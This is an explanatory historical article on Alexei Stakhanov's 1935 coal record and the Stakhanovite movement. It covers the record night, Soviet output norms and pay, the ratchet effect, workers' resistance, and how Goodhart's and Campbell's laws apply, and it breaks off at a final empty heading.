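# The Stakhanovite movement and staged output records under Soviet targets

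## How was Stakhanov's 1935 record made?

The Stakhanovite movement was a Soviet campaign to raise output that began in the coal mines in the late summer of 1935 and spread within weeks to factories, railways and farms. It was named after Alexei Stakhanov, a miner at the Central Irmino pit in the Donets Basin (Donbas) in eastern Ukraine. On the night of 30–31 August 1935, the mine credited him with cutting 102 tons of coal in one shift, about fourteen times a miner's quota. The state then gave the title of Stakhanovite to workers who set records of their own or far exceeded their quotas, and early in 1936 it raised quotas across industry. Arguments about the movement usually return to how much of the 102 tons was Stakhanov's own work.

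### Plans, norms and shock workers

The Soviet state ran industry through plans, whose targets fixed the output that a mine, factory or region had to deliver over a set period. A norm was the output expected of one worker in one shift, and pay depended on it. Under piece rates, a miner earned money by the ton. In *Year of the Stakhanovite*, the historian Lewis Siegelbaum describes a progressive version, in which output above the norm earned a higher rate. For example, at invented rates of one ruble a ton up to a norm of seven tons and two rubles a ton beyond it, a miner who cut seven tons would earn 7 rubles and one who cut fourteen would earn 21.

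Markin (1936), in *The Stakhanovist Movement*, a critical article in a Trotskyist journal, reports that many coal pits had paid each brigade one sum for everything it cut, which the men split almost equally. The pits were only then starting to pay each man separately. Under the older system, a manager would have had little reason to record 102 tons under one man's name.

The party had campaigned for higher output before Stakhanov's record, and from the 1920s it praised "shock workers", who took on urgent or especially heavy tasks. According to Stakhanov's memoir, published in about 1971, Nikita Izotov, a miner at nearby Gorlovka, quadrupled the previous level of productivity in 1932. Izotov also trained weaker miners, and the practice spread under his name. *Along Came Stakhanov* (Kunitz, 1936), an enthusiastic pamphlet from a Moscow publisher, adds that the government gave Izotov many honours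 and invited him to study in the capital. Party officials in the Donbas therefore already knew how a celebrated miner could benefit a pit.

Central Irmino's target in 1935 was 1,200 tons a day, but Stakhanov puts its actual output at 900 to 950 tons, less than 80 per cent of that. Kunitz describes it more favourably, as one of the best mines in the basin, which completed its 1934 plan twenty-seven days early and did not fall below plan until the third quarter of 1935, when it reached 99 per cent. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Kunitz, who was writing a pamphlet, had more reason to flatter the mine. Both, however, describe a mine under pressure, in a region that had fallen two and a half million tons behind schedule by the end of September.

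The pit had 95 pneumatic drills and four compressors to drive them, but in August 1935 each drill yielded only about eight tons a shift, so a lack of machinery was not the cause of the low output. The Soviet historians Mitrofanova and Rogachevskaya give a Soviet average of six to seven tons per drill, compared with fourteen in the German Ruhr, in *To the 50th anniversary of the Stakhanov movement* (1985).

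### The night of 30–31 August

On 23 August the mine's party committee discussed how to meet the annual plan and decided to open a competition among the drill operators. The committee was led by Konstantin Petrov, who ran the Communist Party's branch at the mine as party organiser. Mitrofanova and Rogachevskaya say that Nikolai Mashurov, head of the Nikanor-Vostok section, proposed Stakhanov for a record attempt. Stakhanov had taken a course on the pneumatic drill and passed the state technical examination with top marks.

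Petrov and Mashurov called at Stakhanov's home on the evening of 29 August. According to Stakhanov's memoir, they asked whether the ten to fourteen tons that some miners were cutting was the limit, and he answered that a drill could do far more if the work around it changed. Kunitz gives Stakhanov all the credit for the idea and portrays him as having worked out its meaning by reading Lenin. That is hard to reconcile with Time's *RUSSIA*, a report of December 1935 in which Stakhanov tells foreign journalists that he cannot read handwriting and passes all his letters to Petrov. The same report calls Petrov the man who discovered Stakhanov. It remains uncertain who first thought of the new method, but the party organiser and the section head plainly initiated the attempt.

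The official version soon left them out. In *Сталинское племя стахановцев* ("Stalin's Tribe of Stakhanovites"), which opens with his speech of 17 November 1935 to a national conference of Stakhanovites, Stalin (1936) maintained that the movement had arisen from below, without any pressure from managers and partly against their will. However, Mashurov, a manager, had been in Stakhanov's flat the night before the record.

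The three men's plan changed how the section worked its coal face, the exposed wall of the seam. The face was 85 metres long and had eight ledges, with eight or nine miners on each shift. Previously, each man cut the coal on his own ledge, then laid the drill aside and set timber props to hold up the rock. He had to stop at the end of his ledge because the next one belonged to another miner. Kunitz reports that cutting took only two and a half to three hours of the six-hour shift and propping took the rest. Two shifts a day cut coal and a third did repairs, so each drill ran for five or six hours a day, while the compressors supplied air for twelve. Under the new plan, Stakhanov would work all 85 metres alone and only cut coal. Two proppers would follow him, and Mashurov would manage the timber and air supply.

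Stakhanov spent part of the next day taking the drill apart, washing its parts in kerosene and oiling them, and at nine in the evening he was at the pit. According to Stakhanov, six men went down: himself, the two proppers, Petrov, Mashurov and Mikhailov, the editor of the mine's newspaper. Russian Life's *Did Stakhanov Act Alone?* (2015), a translated article from a regional Russian newspaper, includes Miron Dyukanov, the section's party organiser, and does not mention Mashurov. Both versions include the editor, so even before Stakhanov had cut any coal, the organisers expected to have something to print.

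The sources agree on only one of the two proppers' names. Stakhanov calls them Shchigolev and Kalinin, while Mitrofanova and Rogachevskaya call them Shchigolev and Borisenko. It is unclear which second name is correct.

The timber that Mashurov had promised was not at the face, so the men had to drag some in before they could start. Stakhanov checked the air line for leaks, climbed to the top of the face and began to cut, with the proppers working behind him. He remembered the first hour as uneasy and the rest as steady, with short stops for water. After 5 hours and 45 minutes he had cleared the last ledge.

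In the account that Kunitz prints, Stakhanov says "we measured", which suggests that the party worked out the 102 tons from the size of the cut. The memoir adds that the coal came to more than six railway wagons, but doesn't mention weighing it. Coal in the ground weighs about 1.3 tons per cubic metre, so 102 tons fills about 78 cubic metres. A cut one metre deep along 85 metres of face would produce that much if the seam were about 0.9 metres thick, and the seams at Central Irmino ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 metres. This calculation shows only that the figure is physically possible, because neither account gives the depth of the cut or the thickness of this seam.

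The mine's party committee met the same day and passed a resolution declaring a world record. It instructed every section to study the method by 2 September and scheduled Stakhanov to report to a special meeting of miners the day after. A local newspaper described the shift in detail. Pravda, the party's national daily, gave the news only a paragraph on its last page on 2 September, according to Young (2020). Young's *Immortal through Labor* is an undergraduate thesis that draws on Soviet archives. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the People's Commissar (minister) of Heavy Industry, read the paragraph while on holiday in the Caucasus. A Pravda journalist later recalled that he was "beside himself" at how little coverage the paper had given the story. Ordzhonikidze telephoned his ministry, the party in the Donbas and the editors of Pravda, and on 6 September the paper covered the story again under the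 headline "Soviet Heroes".

Big tonnages did not make news by themselves. Young found a coal trust director's complaint that a driller named Miasnikov had cut 112 tons in June 1935, ten more than Stakhanov, and that "we didn't even notice". Miasnikov's shift did not have Ordzhonikidze's backing.

### What the figures add up to

Sources disagree about the norm that Stakhanov beat. Kunitz gives seven tons, which makes his 102 tons the usual fourteen times the norm; Young gives six, which would make it seventeen times. A larger difficulty is that an ordinary miner did his own propping while cutting his seven tons, whereas two other men did the propping for Stakhanov. A fair comparison has to divide the 102 tons among all three men, which gives 34 tons each. Both figures leave out the men who hauled the coal away. The table compares the two ways of counting with three baselines: the norm, the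 average yield of a drill at the mine that August, and Stakhanov's own earlier average, which was 14 to 15 tons a shift according to a file in Ordzhonikidze's papers cited by Young.

| Output in the record shift | Multiple of the norm (7 tons) | Multiple of the mine's average per drill (8 tons) | Multiple of Stakhanov's earlier average (14.5 tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 tons, credited to one man | 14.6 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
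| 34 tons, one man's share among three | 4.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Markin made much the same correction within months of the record. He calculated 30 to 35 tons per man, two to two and a half times the earlier maximum of 14. But Stalin told the November conference that Stakhanov had raised the norm five- or sixfold, "if not more". That is close to the three-man figure, though Stalin did not explain where his figure came from.

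A gain of 2.3 times per man is large for one night, and longer drilling time explains only part of Stakhanov's output. If he used to cut 14.5 tons in two and a half to three hours of drilling, he cut five to six tons an hour. At that rate, 5 hours and 45 minutes would have yielded about 30 tons. He cut 102, or nearly 18 tons an hour, more than three times his earlier rate. The tonnage comes from a ministry file and the hours from a propaganda pamphlet, and neither records a timed shift. Stakhanov's memoir puts his earlier output at only up to ten tons, which would make the increase even larger.

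Part of the gap can be explained. The same ministry file gives Stakhanov's best shift before August as 25 tons. At the old drilling hours, that is eight to ten tons an hour, or about 50 tons over the length of the record shift. The file also gives his average after August as 60 to 70 tons. If that is right, the new arrangement could regularly produce roughly double the 30 tons expected from longer drilling alone, although a famous miner could also count on better service than his workmates. The remaining 30 or 40 tons of the record were specific to that night.

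Stakhanov's record could have had several causes. A miner on a short ledge had no room to turn and lost his rhythm whenever he stopped to prop, but Stakhanov had the whole face free and could keep working. His drill had just been cleaned, and a section head watched over the air supply. Effort may also have contributed. Markin argues that record-setters worked at an intensity they could not keep up, and notes that Stakhanovite brigades came to include a man whose job was to relieve tired workers. The coal may have mattered too, since a soft or thick seam gives more tons for the same work, but none of these accounts describes the coal in that face. The surviving figures are not enough to divide the gain among these causes.

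### Was it staged?

Reference works often describe Stakhanov's record as staged. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Stakhanov, Aleksei* calls his records "carefully staged" by the party, and MaNDA's *Stakhanov's fake party legend and the real origin of Stakhanovism*, a Hungarian article, describes a planned party action to bring Western work organisation into Soviet industry. "Staged" can refer to at least three accusations: that the mine reported more coal than was cut, that managers gave Stakhanov conditions no ordinary miner had, and that one man took the credit for a team's work. The evidence for each differs a good deal.

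Miners at Central Irmino said at once that someone had added other men's coal to Stakhanov's total. The mine responded with more high-output shifts. Dyukanov cut 115 tons on the night of 3–4 September, and a younger miner, Kontsedalov, cut 125 tons on 5 September. These shifts are limited evidence because the same party committee was promoting them. Still, later critics who could have alleged fraud mostly did not. In October 1988, as Soviet censorship was loosening, the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda called the achievements puffery because helpers had done the support work while the tally went to Stakhanov alone. Siegelbaum, who wrote the first English-language study of the movement, *Stakhanovism and the Politics of Productivity in the USSR, 1935–1941* (1988), states the 102 tons as a fact in his later essay. Young argues from conference transcripts that Commissar Ordzhonikidze wanted real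 growth and was never content with made-up numbers, but that is weak evidence about a shift he heard of from a newspaper. The charge that the tonnage was invented is unproven, but it has not been refuted either, since the only people known to have measured the coal had an interest in the result.

There is much less doubt that Stakhanov worked under special conditions, because the Soviet accounts describe them with some pride. He had an entire face, two proppers, and a section head to look after his supplies. The missing timber shows that the arrangements were imperfect, but no other miner at the pit had anything like them that night. Claims that managers also chose easy ground for him are based on evidence from elsewhere. In the *Russian Life* article, a former rate-setter at a gold mine recalls choosing the loosest rock for future Stakhanovites and giving them a team of helpers. This was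 a later practice in another industry, and it does not show that anyone chose Stakhanov's seam for its softness.

The record was beyond serious dispute a team effort, wrongly credited to Stakhanov alone. Ordzhonikidze, the movement's chief sponsor, told the November 1935 conference that it was untrue that a single man had produced the coal: "These 102 tons were produced by an entire brigade." The quotation was reported by Markin, an opponent, but it agrees with every detailed account of the shift. Petrov went further in August 1985, telling Serge Schmemann of the New York Times that anybody else could have been the first, because success depended on the new system of extraction and not on the individual at the face.

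Petrov meant this as a defence, and it was the defence Soviet historians preferred. Mitrofanova and Rogachevskaya saw the essence of the record as the separation of cutting from propping, which kept the drills from standing idle. Even Komsomolskaya Pravda conceded that the method had eventually raised productivity. The argument has some merit, since the mine had drills and compressed air to spare and used both far better when one driller could clear a face in a shift.

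But dividing the labour does not by itself raise output per man. Three miners working the old way at Stakhanov's earlier average would have cut and propped about 43 tons between them. If specialisation only spared each man the other's job, the total would still be 43 tons, so all three men, including the proppers, had to work faster to reach 102. In the old routine, 14.5 tons of coal required three to three and a half hours of propping, so 102 tons should have required 21 to 25 hours. Shchigolev and his partner had less than twelve hours between them. They either set fewer props than usual or worked at about twice the ordinary pace.

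## How did the record raise norms, and what followed?

Other miners soon overtook Stakhanov's 102 tons. Markin reports that by late November 1935 one had cut 406 tons in a shift and another, Borisov, had cut almost 800, or 46 times the norm. This implies that Borisov's norm was about 17 tons, more than double the seven at Central Irmino. Conditions in the two pits clearly differed, so the two men's tonnages are hardly comparable.

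The race had also spread beyond coal. Alexander Busygin, a smith at the Gorky car factory, made 1,050 shaft parts against a norm of 675, according to Young. He exceeded his norm by only about half, yet he became as famous as miners who reported ten or twenty times theirs. Nikolai Smetanin shaped 1,400 pairs of shoes in a shift. The weavers Dusya and Maria Vinogradova went from 70 looms to 144 and eventually to 216. When another weaver told the November conference that she was preparing to take on 150, the Vinogradovas shouted back that they would take 208.

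Few of these workers could repeat their records daily. Soviet newspapers boasted that Busygin forged up to 127 crankshafts an hour while Ford's smiths made 100, but Markin points out that Ford's men kept up their rate every hour. On the days after his record, Busygin stood idle for up to two hours at a time because nobody had prepared his equipment. One Stakhanovite mining brigade cut 80 to 90 tons one day, 8 the next, then 92, then 20, an average of about 51.

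### From the Kremlin to the new norms

The government already wanted more output per worker before Stakhanov's shift. Feldman (2023), in *The first All-Union meeting of workers and female Stakhanovites*, explains that higher productivity was supposed to supply over 40 per cent of industrial growth under the second five-year plan (1933–1937), but that by early 1935 productivity was falling behind the plan. That May, factory directors and heavy industry officials asked for more realistic planning and dismissed special "shock days" as a thing of the past. The Stakhanovite movement gave Stalin a way to raise output without much new investment.

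The national conference of Stakhanovites met in Moscow from 14 to 17 November. Workers gave 49 of the 83 speeches, and within three weeks the state had printed 250,000 copies of the proceedings. Feldman argues that party officials prepared the workers' texts to a pattern, since many contain the same passage about sabotage by specialists. One engine driver's published speech includes a story, missing from the Pravda version, about attempts to wreck his train.

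In *Speech at the First All-Union Conference of Stakhanovites*, Stalin (1935) called the existing norms a brake on industry and said new ones should lie "somewhere between" them and what people like Stakhanov had achieved. He called proposals to abolish norms altogether stupid, because a planned economy could not work without them. He also rejected calls to raise norms at once to the level of the records, because less skilled workers could not meet them.

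That left a very wide range, but Stalin gave one example with numbers. Maria Demchenko, a celebrated farm worker, had harvested over 500 centners of sugar beet per hectare (a centner is 100 kilograms), while the Ukrainian average was 130 to 132. He proposed a standard of 200 to 250 for 1936, which would close between a fifth and a third of the gap between the average and the record. The same rule applied to coal would have raised the norm at Central Irmino from seven tons to between 25 and 37, more than any miner who did his own propping could have cut.

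The party's Central Committee discussed the norms at its plenum of 21–25 December. Two days later, the newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1935) printed the resolution on industry and transport "in connection with the Stakhanov movement". According to Feldman, the commissars for heavy industry, light industry, food and timber wanted to tie the new norms to better equipment and to consult the workers. Andrei Andreev, a member of the Politburo (the party's ruling committee), wanted to throw out all the norm-setting handbooks as junk. Feldman reads Andreev's speech as a veiled statement of Stalin's view.

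Siegelbaum dates the general increase in norms to early 1936. Feldman gives increases ranging from 13–20 per cent in iron and steel to 55 per cent in aircraft manufacture, but links them to a decree of 10 March 1935, almost six months before the record. That date is doubtful because Feldman takes the percentages from a later page of a 1988 book by Kozlov and Khlevniuk than the pages he cites on the November conference, so they may belong to the 1936 revision. If the earlier date is right, the record strengthened a policy that had already begun. In either case, the increases were tiny compared with the records. The increase in iron and steel was also far below the roughly 50 to 90 per cent that Stalin had suggested for beet, though the increase in aircraft manufacture fell within that range.

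Even a modest increase was hard on workers who could not meet the old norm. Zykin (2026), in *The Stakhanov movement in the forestry industry*, cites a January 1936 report from the Soviet Far East that about 5 per cent of loggers there were beating their norms, including 282 who produced more than three times the norm. The average logger met only 70 to 80 per cent of it. Officials nevertheless saw higher norms and more Stakhanovites as the solution. If the norm had risen by 25 per cent, a logger who had been meeting 75 per cent of it would have met only 60 per cent with the same output.

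### What a higher norm did to pay

Earnings mattered more in 1935 than a few years before. Markin explains that the state was abolishing food rationing, so workers now needed rubles to buy what they had received through factory canteens and cooperatives. Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, told the conference that many Stakhanovites had simply wanted to earn more.

The invented rates used earlier, one ruble a ton up to a norm of seven tons and two rubles a ton beyond it, show how a new norm affects pay. If the norm rises 25 per cent, to 8.75 tons, and the pay for meeting it stays at 7 rubles, the basic rate falls from 1 ruble to 80 kopecks a ton and the higher rate from 2 rubles to 1.60.

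| Tons cut in a shift | Pay under the old norm | Pay under the new norm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.00 rubles | 5.60 rubles | −20% |
| 10 | 13.00 rubles | 9.00 rubles | −31% |
| 60 | 113.00 rubles | 89.00 rubles | −21% |

A miner who had only just met the old norm loses a fifth of his pay. A miner slightly above it loses even more, because most of his extra coal no longer earns the higher rate. The record-setter also loses about a fifth, but he still earns almost sixteen times as much as the miner who had only just met the old norm. He also gained far more from his new working conditions than he lost to the new norm. Without those conditions, he would have produced 14 tons a shift and earned only 21 rubles, even under the old norm.

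Actual pay gaps were smaller than in this example but still large. Markin quotes monthly earnings of 400 to 500 rubles for an ordinary miner and more than 1,600 for a Stakhanovite. Most Stakhanovites earned far less. Feldman found that only 5.7 per cent of 2,500 Stakhanovites at the Uralmash engineering works earned twice an ordinary worker's wage in June 1936, so the rest had less extra pay to offset a higher norm.

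### The ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is economists' term for the loss of incentive that occurs when good results lead to higher targets. Bhaskar (2014) notes that the problem was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning, citing Joseph Berliner's 1957 work. If a factory met or exceeded its plan target, planners raised the target for later years, so its manager had a reason to hold output back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled this as a multi-period choice in which an enterprise weighs the reward for better performance today against more ambitious targets in future.

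A simpler version of Weitzman's model, without uncertainty, is enough to show the size of the effect. The manager earns a bonus b for each unit above target and loses b for each unit below it. Each year the planners move the target toward actual output by a fraction λ of the gap between them. The manager discounts future income at a rate r.

Suppose the factory makes one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. The manager gains b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, as the target drifts back towards normal output. Each of these increases reduces the manager's bonus. Discounted to the present, the losses form a geometric series:

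bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + … = bλ/(r + λ)

Subtracting the losses from the original gain leaves the true incentive:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the later losses come to 0.8b, and the manager keeps one fifth of the bonus. If the planners did not change the target, λ would be zero and the manager would keep all of it. The manager keeps the same fraction for a permanent increase in output, because it amounts to one extra unit every year. At the λ of 0.2 to 0.3 that Stalin's beet example roughly implies, the manager would keep between a quarter and a third.

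The formula fits a manager with an individual plan target better than it fits a miner, whose norm applied to many people. If a norm follows the average output of 100 miners, one who cuts an extra ton raises the average by only a hundredth of a ton, so he bears a hundredth of the later loss. With the same values of r and λ, he loses 0.008b, less than 1 per cent of his bonus, while the other 99 together lose about 0.79b. Each miner therefore has a reason to beat the norm, but a stronger reason to stop the others from beating it. The Soviet government made this conflict worse by considering record outputs as well as the average when it set new norms.

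Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The Soviet economy* that the system rewarded high performance at first and then penalised it with higher expectations. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys of company managers from 2011 to 2019, also finds that targets rose after good results, but rejects the idea that this weakened the managers' incentives. Those managers, however, worked under very different conditions from Soviet workers.

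### Resistance and charges of sabotage

Some workers feared that high output would lead to lower piece rates even before the state changed the norms. Markin reports that at one aircraft factory, a worker named Karpov told a workmate who regularly beat the norm to slow down and ask for better piece rates instead. The workmate reported him, and the management dismissed Karpov, then took him back after he repented. His fear was reasonable, since managers at several enterprises had cut piece rates straight after the first records.

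Workers also had more immediate complaints. In Stakhanov's pit, the new division of labour cut the number of miners at the coal face from 36 to 24, and some of the others had to take lower-paid work as proppers. In some factories, Stakhanovites used up so much of the available work that their neighbours stood idle. Reactions ranged from mockery to violence. One woman found a dirty broom on her loom with a note offering it as a bouquet for her three norms. An Odessa worker attacked a Stakhanovite with an iron bar, and a court imprisoned two steelworkers, one for four years and the other for two, for threatening to kill another Stakhanovite. Markin also reports two murders of Stakhanovites. A military tribunal passed death sentences in one of those cases.

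Markin was a biased source. Van Rossum (1990), in *Western Studies of Soviet Labour during the Thirties*, identifies the name as a pseudonym of Lev Sedov, the son of Stalin's exiled rival Leon Trotsky. But he took these incidents from Soviet newspapers, whose editors had a different bias because the party wanted examples of class enemies in action. Feldman considers some of the terror cases that Andreev described in December plainly contrived. The hostility is well documented, but newspaper reports of murders are poor evidence of the killers' motives.

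Open collective protest had become almost impossible by then. The state met strikes with violence, but absenteeism and wasted working time proved harder to suppress, according to Filtzer in *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system*. Because labour was scarce, a worker's best means of resistance was to leave for another job, which Deutscher (1950), in *Soviet Trade Unions*, calls the substitute for strikes. Not all of this was a response to Stakhanovism, since annual departures fell from 152 per cent of the workforce in 1930 to 88 per cent in 1936, according to figures that van Rossum takes from Filtzer's earlier book.

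Engineers and managers, who had to keep a whole plant running, also faced accusations. Siegelbaum notes that they knew how special treatment for record-setters disrupted production and supplies, but Stalin treated such objections as conservatism. He told the conference that railway experts had insisted that freight trains could not average more than 13 or 14 kilometres an hour, that the leadership had removed them with "a light tap on the jaw", and that trains now averaged 18 or 19. Experts in other industries could expect the same treatment. Managers who complied still risked blame, because officials often explained the movement's failures as sabotage. In June 1936 a council of heavy-industry managers openly condemned record-setting. According to Feldman, Stalin's later mass repressions struck managers and engineers first.

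### Did output rise?

Commissar Ordzhonikidze told the conference that the movement could raise output two- to fourfold, and Kunitz wrote of a "tremendous advance in output" in almost all industries in the first months of 1936. Stakhanov reported a smaller gain at his own mine, telling the conference that daily output had risen by about a third, from 900–980 tons to 1,200–1,300. He also said that well over a hundred miners there were producing two to four norms or more. These statements are hard to reconcile if he meant coal cutters on an ordinary day, because a hundred men each cutting two norms of seven tons would produce 1,400 tons, more than the whole mine's reported output.

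Markin reports that the mine's output barely rose, from 8,065 tons in September to 8,120 in October, an increase of 0.7 per cent. But a mine producing over 900 tons a day should yield at least 27,000 tons a month, so these figures cannot cover the whole of Central Irmino for a full month. They may cover only the section where Stakhanov worked. September's total averages 269 tons a day, or about 7.5 tons for each of the 36 miners Markin mentions, if they cut all of it. That is close to the norm, which suggests the figures cover one section, though Markin does not say what they include. If they do cover one section, its output had stalled after the first records, but they do not contradict Stakhanov's figure for the whole mine.

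Separating cutting from propping probably did help, at least at a mine with idle drills, but the national results for coal were less encouraging. Feldman calls January 1936 a "month of records" whose outcome stunned the leadership, as output fell in several industries. Coal production dropped from 359,000 tons a day in December 1935 to 320,000 in June 1936, and in December 1936 it was still 5,000 tons a day lower than a year earlier. December 1935 is a high baseline that already includes any gains from the first three months of campaigning, but the movement did not produce continued growth over the next twelve months.

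Some of the extra output also came from longer hours. At an artillery factory in the Urals, workers put in 250 to 300 hours in January 1936 instead of the prescribed 150. Injuries in the metal industry rose 20 per cent compared with 1935, and at one factory 77 per cent of the shells made that January failed to meet specifications.

Soviet industry as a whole grew quickly in these years. Davies and colleagues describe a remarkable upsurge of production and productivity between 1934 and 1936, but attribute the wider recovery to better harvests, more moderate policies and the completion of projects begun earlier. The recovery was also under way more than a year before Stakhanov's shift. Van Rossum reports that Siegelbaum's 1988 study rejects the older view that the movement significantly increased production. Siegelbaum's reading seems the safest, since nobody has separated the movement's effect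 from that of new machinery and a better-fed workforce.

By the end of 1937 even the party leadership had doubts about records. That December, party organisations held special Stakhanovite periods in which Ivan Gudov, a milling-machine operator, reached 9,000 per cent of his norm. The New York Times correspondent Harold Denny reported in *Stakhanovists*, a dispatch reprinted in February 1938, that Gudov worked two machines instead of one and that engineers had rebuilt each to take 20 parts at a time instead of one. Those changes alone would allow about 40 times the usual output. Faster work and help from the rest of the plant would account for the remaining factor of little more than two. Over the same weeks, railway freight loadings fell and oil production slipped from 87 to 85 per cent of plan, while coal improved slightly.

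The Moscow party committee had planned to follow this with a month of records in January 1938. The Central Committee cancelled it, rebuked local leaders for acting without permission, and scheduled a Stakhanovite month for March instead, to bring more workers into the movement.

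## Is the record a case of Goodhart's or Campbell's law?

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both fit the Stakhanovite movement better than they fit the record night shift that started it. Both laws come from the social sciences of the 1970s and describe how a number can improve while the thing it stands for does not. In January 1936, for example, Stakhanovites set many records, but output fell in several industries. The two laws are often treated as the same idea, but they make different claims.

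### What the two laws claim

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account by Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, explains that each country picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the targeted measures seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He meant it as a humorous aside and was surprised when others took it seriously. The usual printed source is Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper about Britain's troubled experience with a monetary system it had adopted in 1971.

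Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns relationships that are real but depend on the institutions of the period the data cover. At Central Irmino, for example, a miner's tonnage was a fair guide to output per man as long as every miner set his own props.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. According to McIntyre (2000), Strathern was following an essay by Keith Hoskin from the year before. This version is much broader than Goodhart's remark because it applies even without an earlier statistical relationship.

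*Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) is about public programmes and the officials who run them. In it, the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His example of American police departments shows both effects. Under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes, some officers corrupted the indicator by not recording complaints until they had solved them. The pressure also corrupted the justice system, because burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

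Campbell discusses Soviet production quotas in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, citing research by David Granick and Joseph Berliner as evidence that the problem may be universal. The value, weight or number of a factory's products was a useful measure of its productivity, but once one of these became the official goal, the factory changed what it made to suit the measure. The passage is about the output of whole factories and does not mention Stakhanov.

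*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's law, which describes people exploiting a measure, from Goodhart's law, which describes an inference that fails when the rules change. A central bank could run into Goodhart's problem without anyone behaving dishonestly.

### Did anyone care about records before August 1935?

Both laws apply only to numbers that people use to make decisions. Campbell compared Chicago's election results with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had hardly any safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

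Before August 1935, little depended on a miner's best shift. Managers watched the mine's total output, which had a plan target, and each miner's ordinary tonnage, which determined his pay. Nobody noticed when Miasnikov cut 112 tons in a shift that June. Within two weeks of Stakhanov's shift, a large one-night figure could put a miner in Pravda, and by December the state was using such figures to argue for higher norms. Records then multiplied and became more extreme, as Campbell's law predicts.

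The organisers of the first record were therefore promoting a new indicator more than gaming an old one, as there was no official measure of record shifts for them to respond to. They did expect some reward, since they had seen what Izotov's fame brought and took a newspaper editor down the pit with them.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. Here the proxy was the tonnage credited to one man in one shift, and the goal was more coal per worker, day after day. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) by which pursuing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. Their categories are broader than Goodhart's original remark, so a case can fit one of them without fitting the remark.

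Regressional failure comes from choosing the highest scores. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. A very high M usually reflects a high G and some good luck, so G tends to be lower than M suggests.

Some invented numbers show how misleading a maximum can be. Suppose that miners' shifts average 14 tons with a standard deviation of 4 tons, and that they follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). One shift in 1,000 will exceed 26.4 tons, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The best of 1,000 shifts will sometimes be well above that mark, and its expected value is 3.24 standard deviations above the average:

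14 + 3.24 × 4 ≈ 27 tons

Nobody has changed the method of work, and the average is still 14 tons. The record also depends on how many shifts people count. The best of 100 shifts would be about 24 tons, and the best of 10,000 about 29, so a region could break its record just by having more miners try.

The miner who cut those 27 tons will probably not do it again. If all the miners are equally good, his expected output next shift is 14 tons. If half the variance comes from lasting differences between miners, he should keep half of his 13-ton lead, for an expected 20.5 tons.

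Luck of this kind could explain Stakhanov's best shift before August, 25 tons, which is the expected best of 200 shifts with the same invented numbers. It can't explain the 102 tons. For the best of 1,000 shifts to reach 102 tons by chance, the standard deviation would have to be about 27 tons, nearly twice the average output. The organisers also prepared one shift and announced its result, rather than picking the best of a thousand.

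Selection matters more for the later records, which newspapers chose from a whole country's attempts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, M = G + noise, and shows that the size of the problem depends on how often extreme noise occurs. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the effect is weak. But if extreme noise is much more common than extreme values of the goal, the relationship can reverse among the top scores, so that a higher M goes with a lower G. For Stakhanovites, the "noise" included rebuilt machines and extra helpers, which could multiply a result many times. Gudov's 9,000 per cent of his norm probably reflects the work of the engineers who rebuilt his machines more than how much a milling-machine operator could produce. There is no good evidence on whether the relationship reversed.

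Extremal failure occurs when a very high score is possible only under conditions where the usual relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. Stakhanov's record fits this well. Up to about 25 tons, a miner cut the coal and did the propping himself, so his tally equaled output per man. A tally of 102 tons was possible only with two proppers, so treating it as one man's output would overstate output per man by a factor of three.

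That factor of three can also be described as a causal failure, in which an intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Crediting three men's work to Stakhanov alone added no coal, although the new division of labour and the faster work increased output.

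Adversarial failure requires people whose goals differ from those of whoever uses the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law here, along with the cobra effect, which is named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. In their model of the cobra effect, someone working for a reward changes a cause of the measured number that had always been constant. The number of helpers was such a cause at Central Irmino, where miners had always set their own props. But the conflict of goals is hard to find there. Petrov wanted a famous record and a mine that met its plan, and the leadership in Moscow was glad to have both. Managers elsewhere had more of a conflict later, when they had to produce records to avoid accusations of conservatism even if the rest of the plant suffered.

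### How well do the laws fit?

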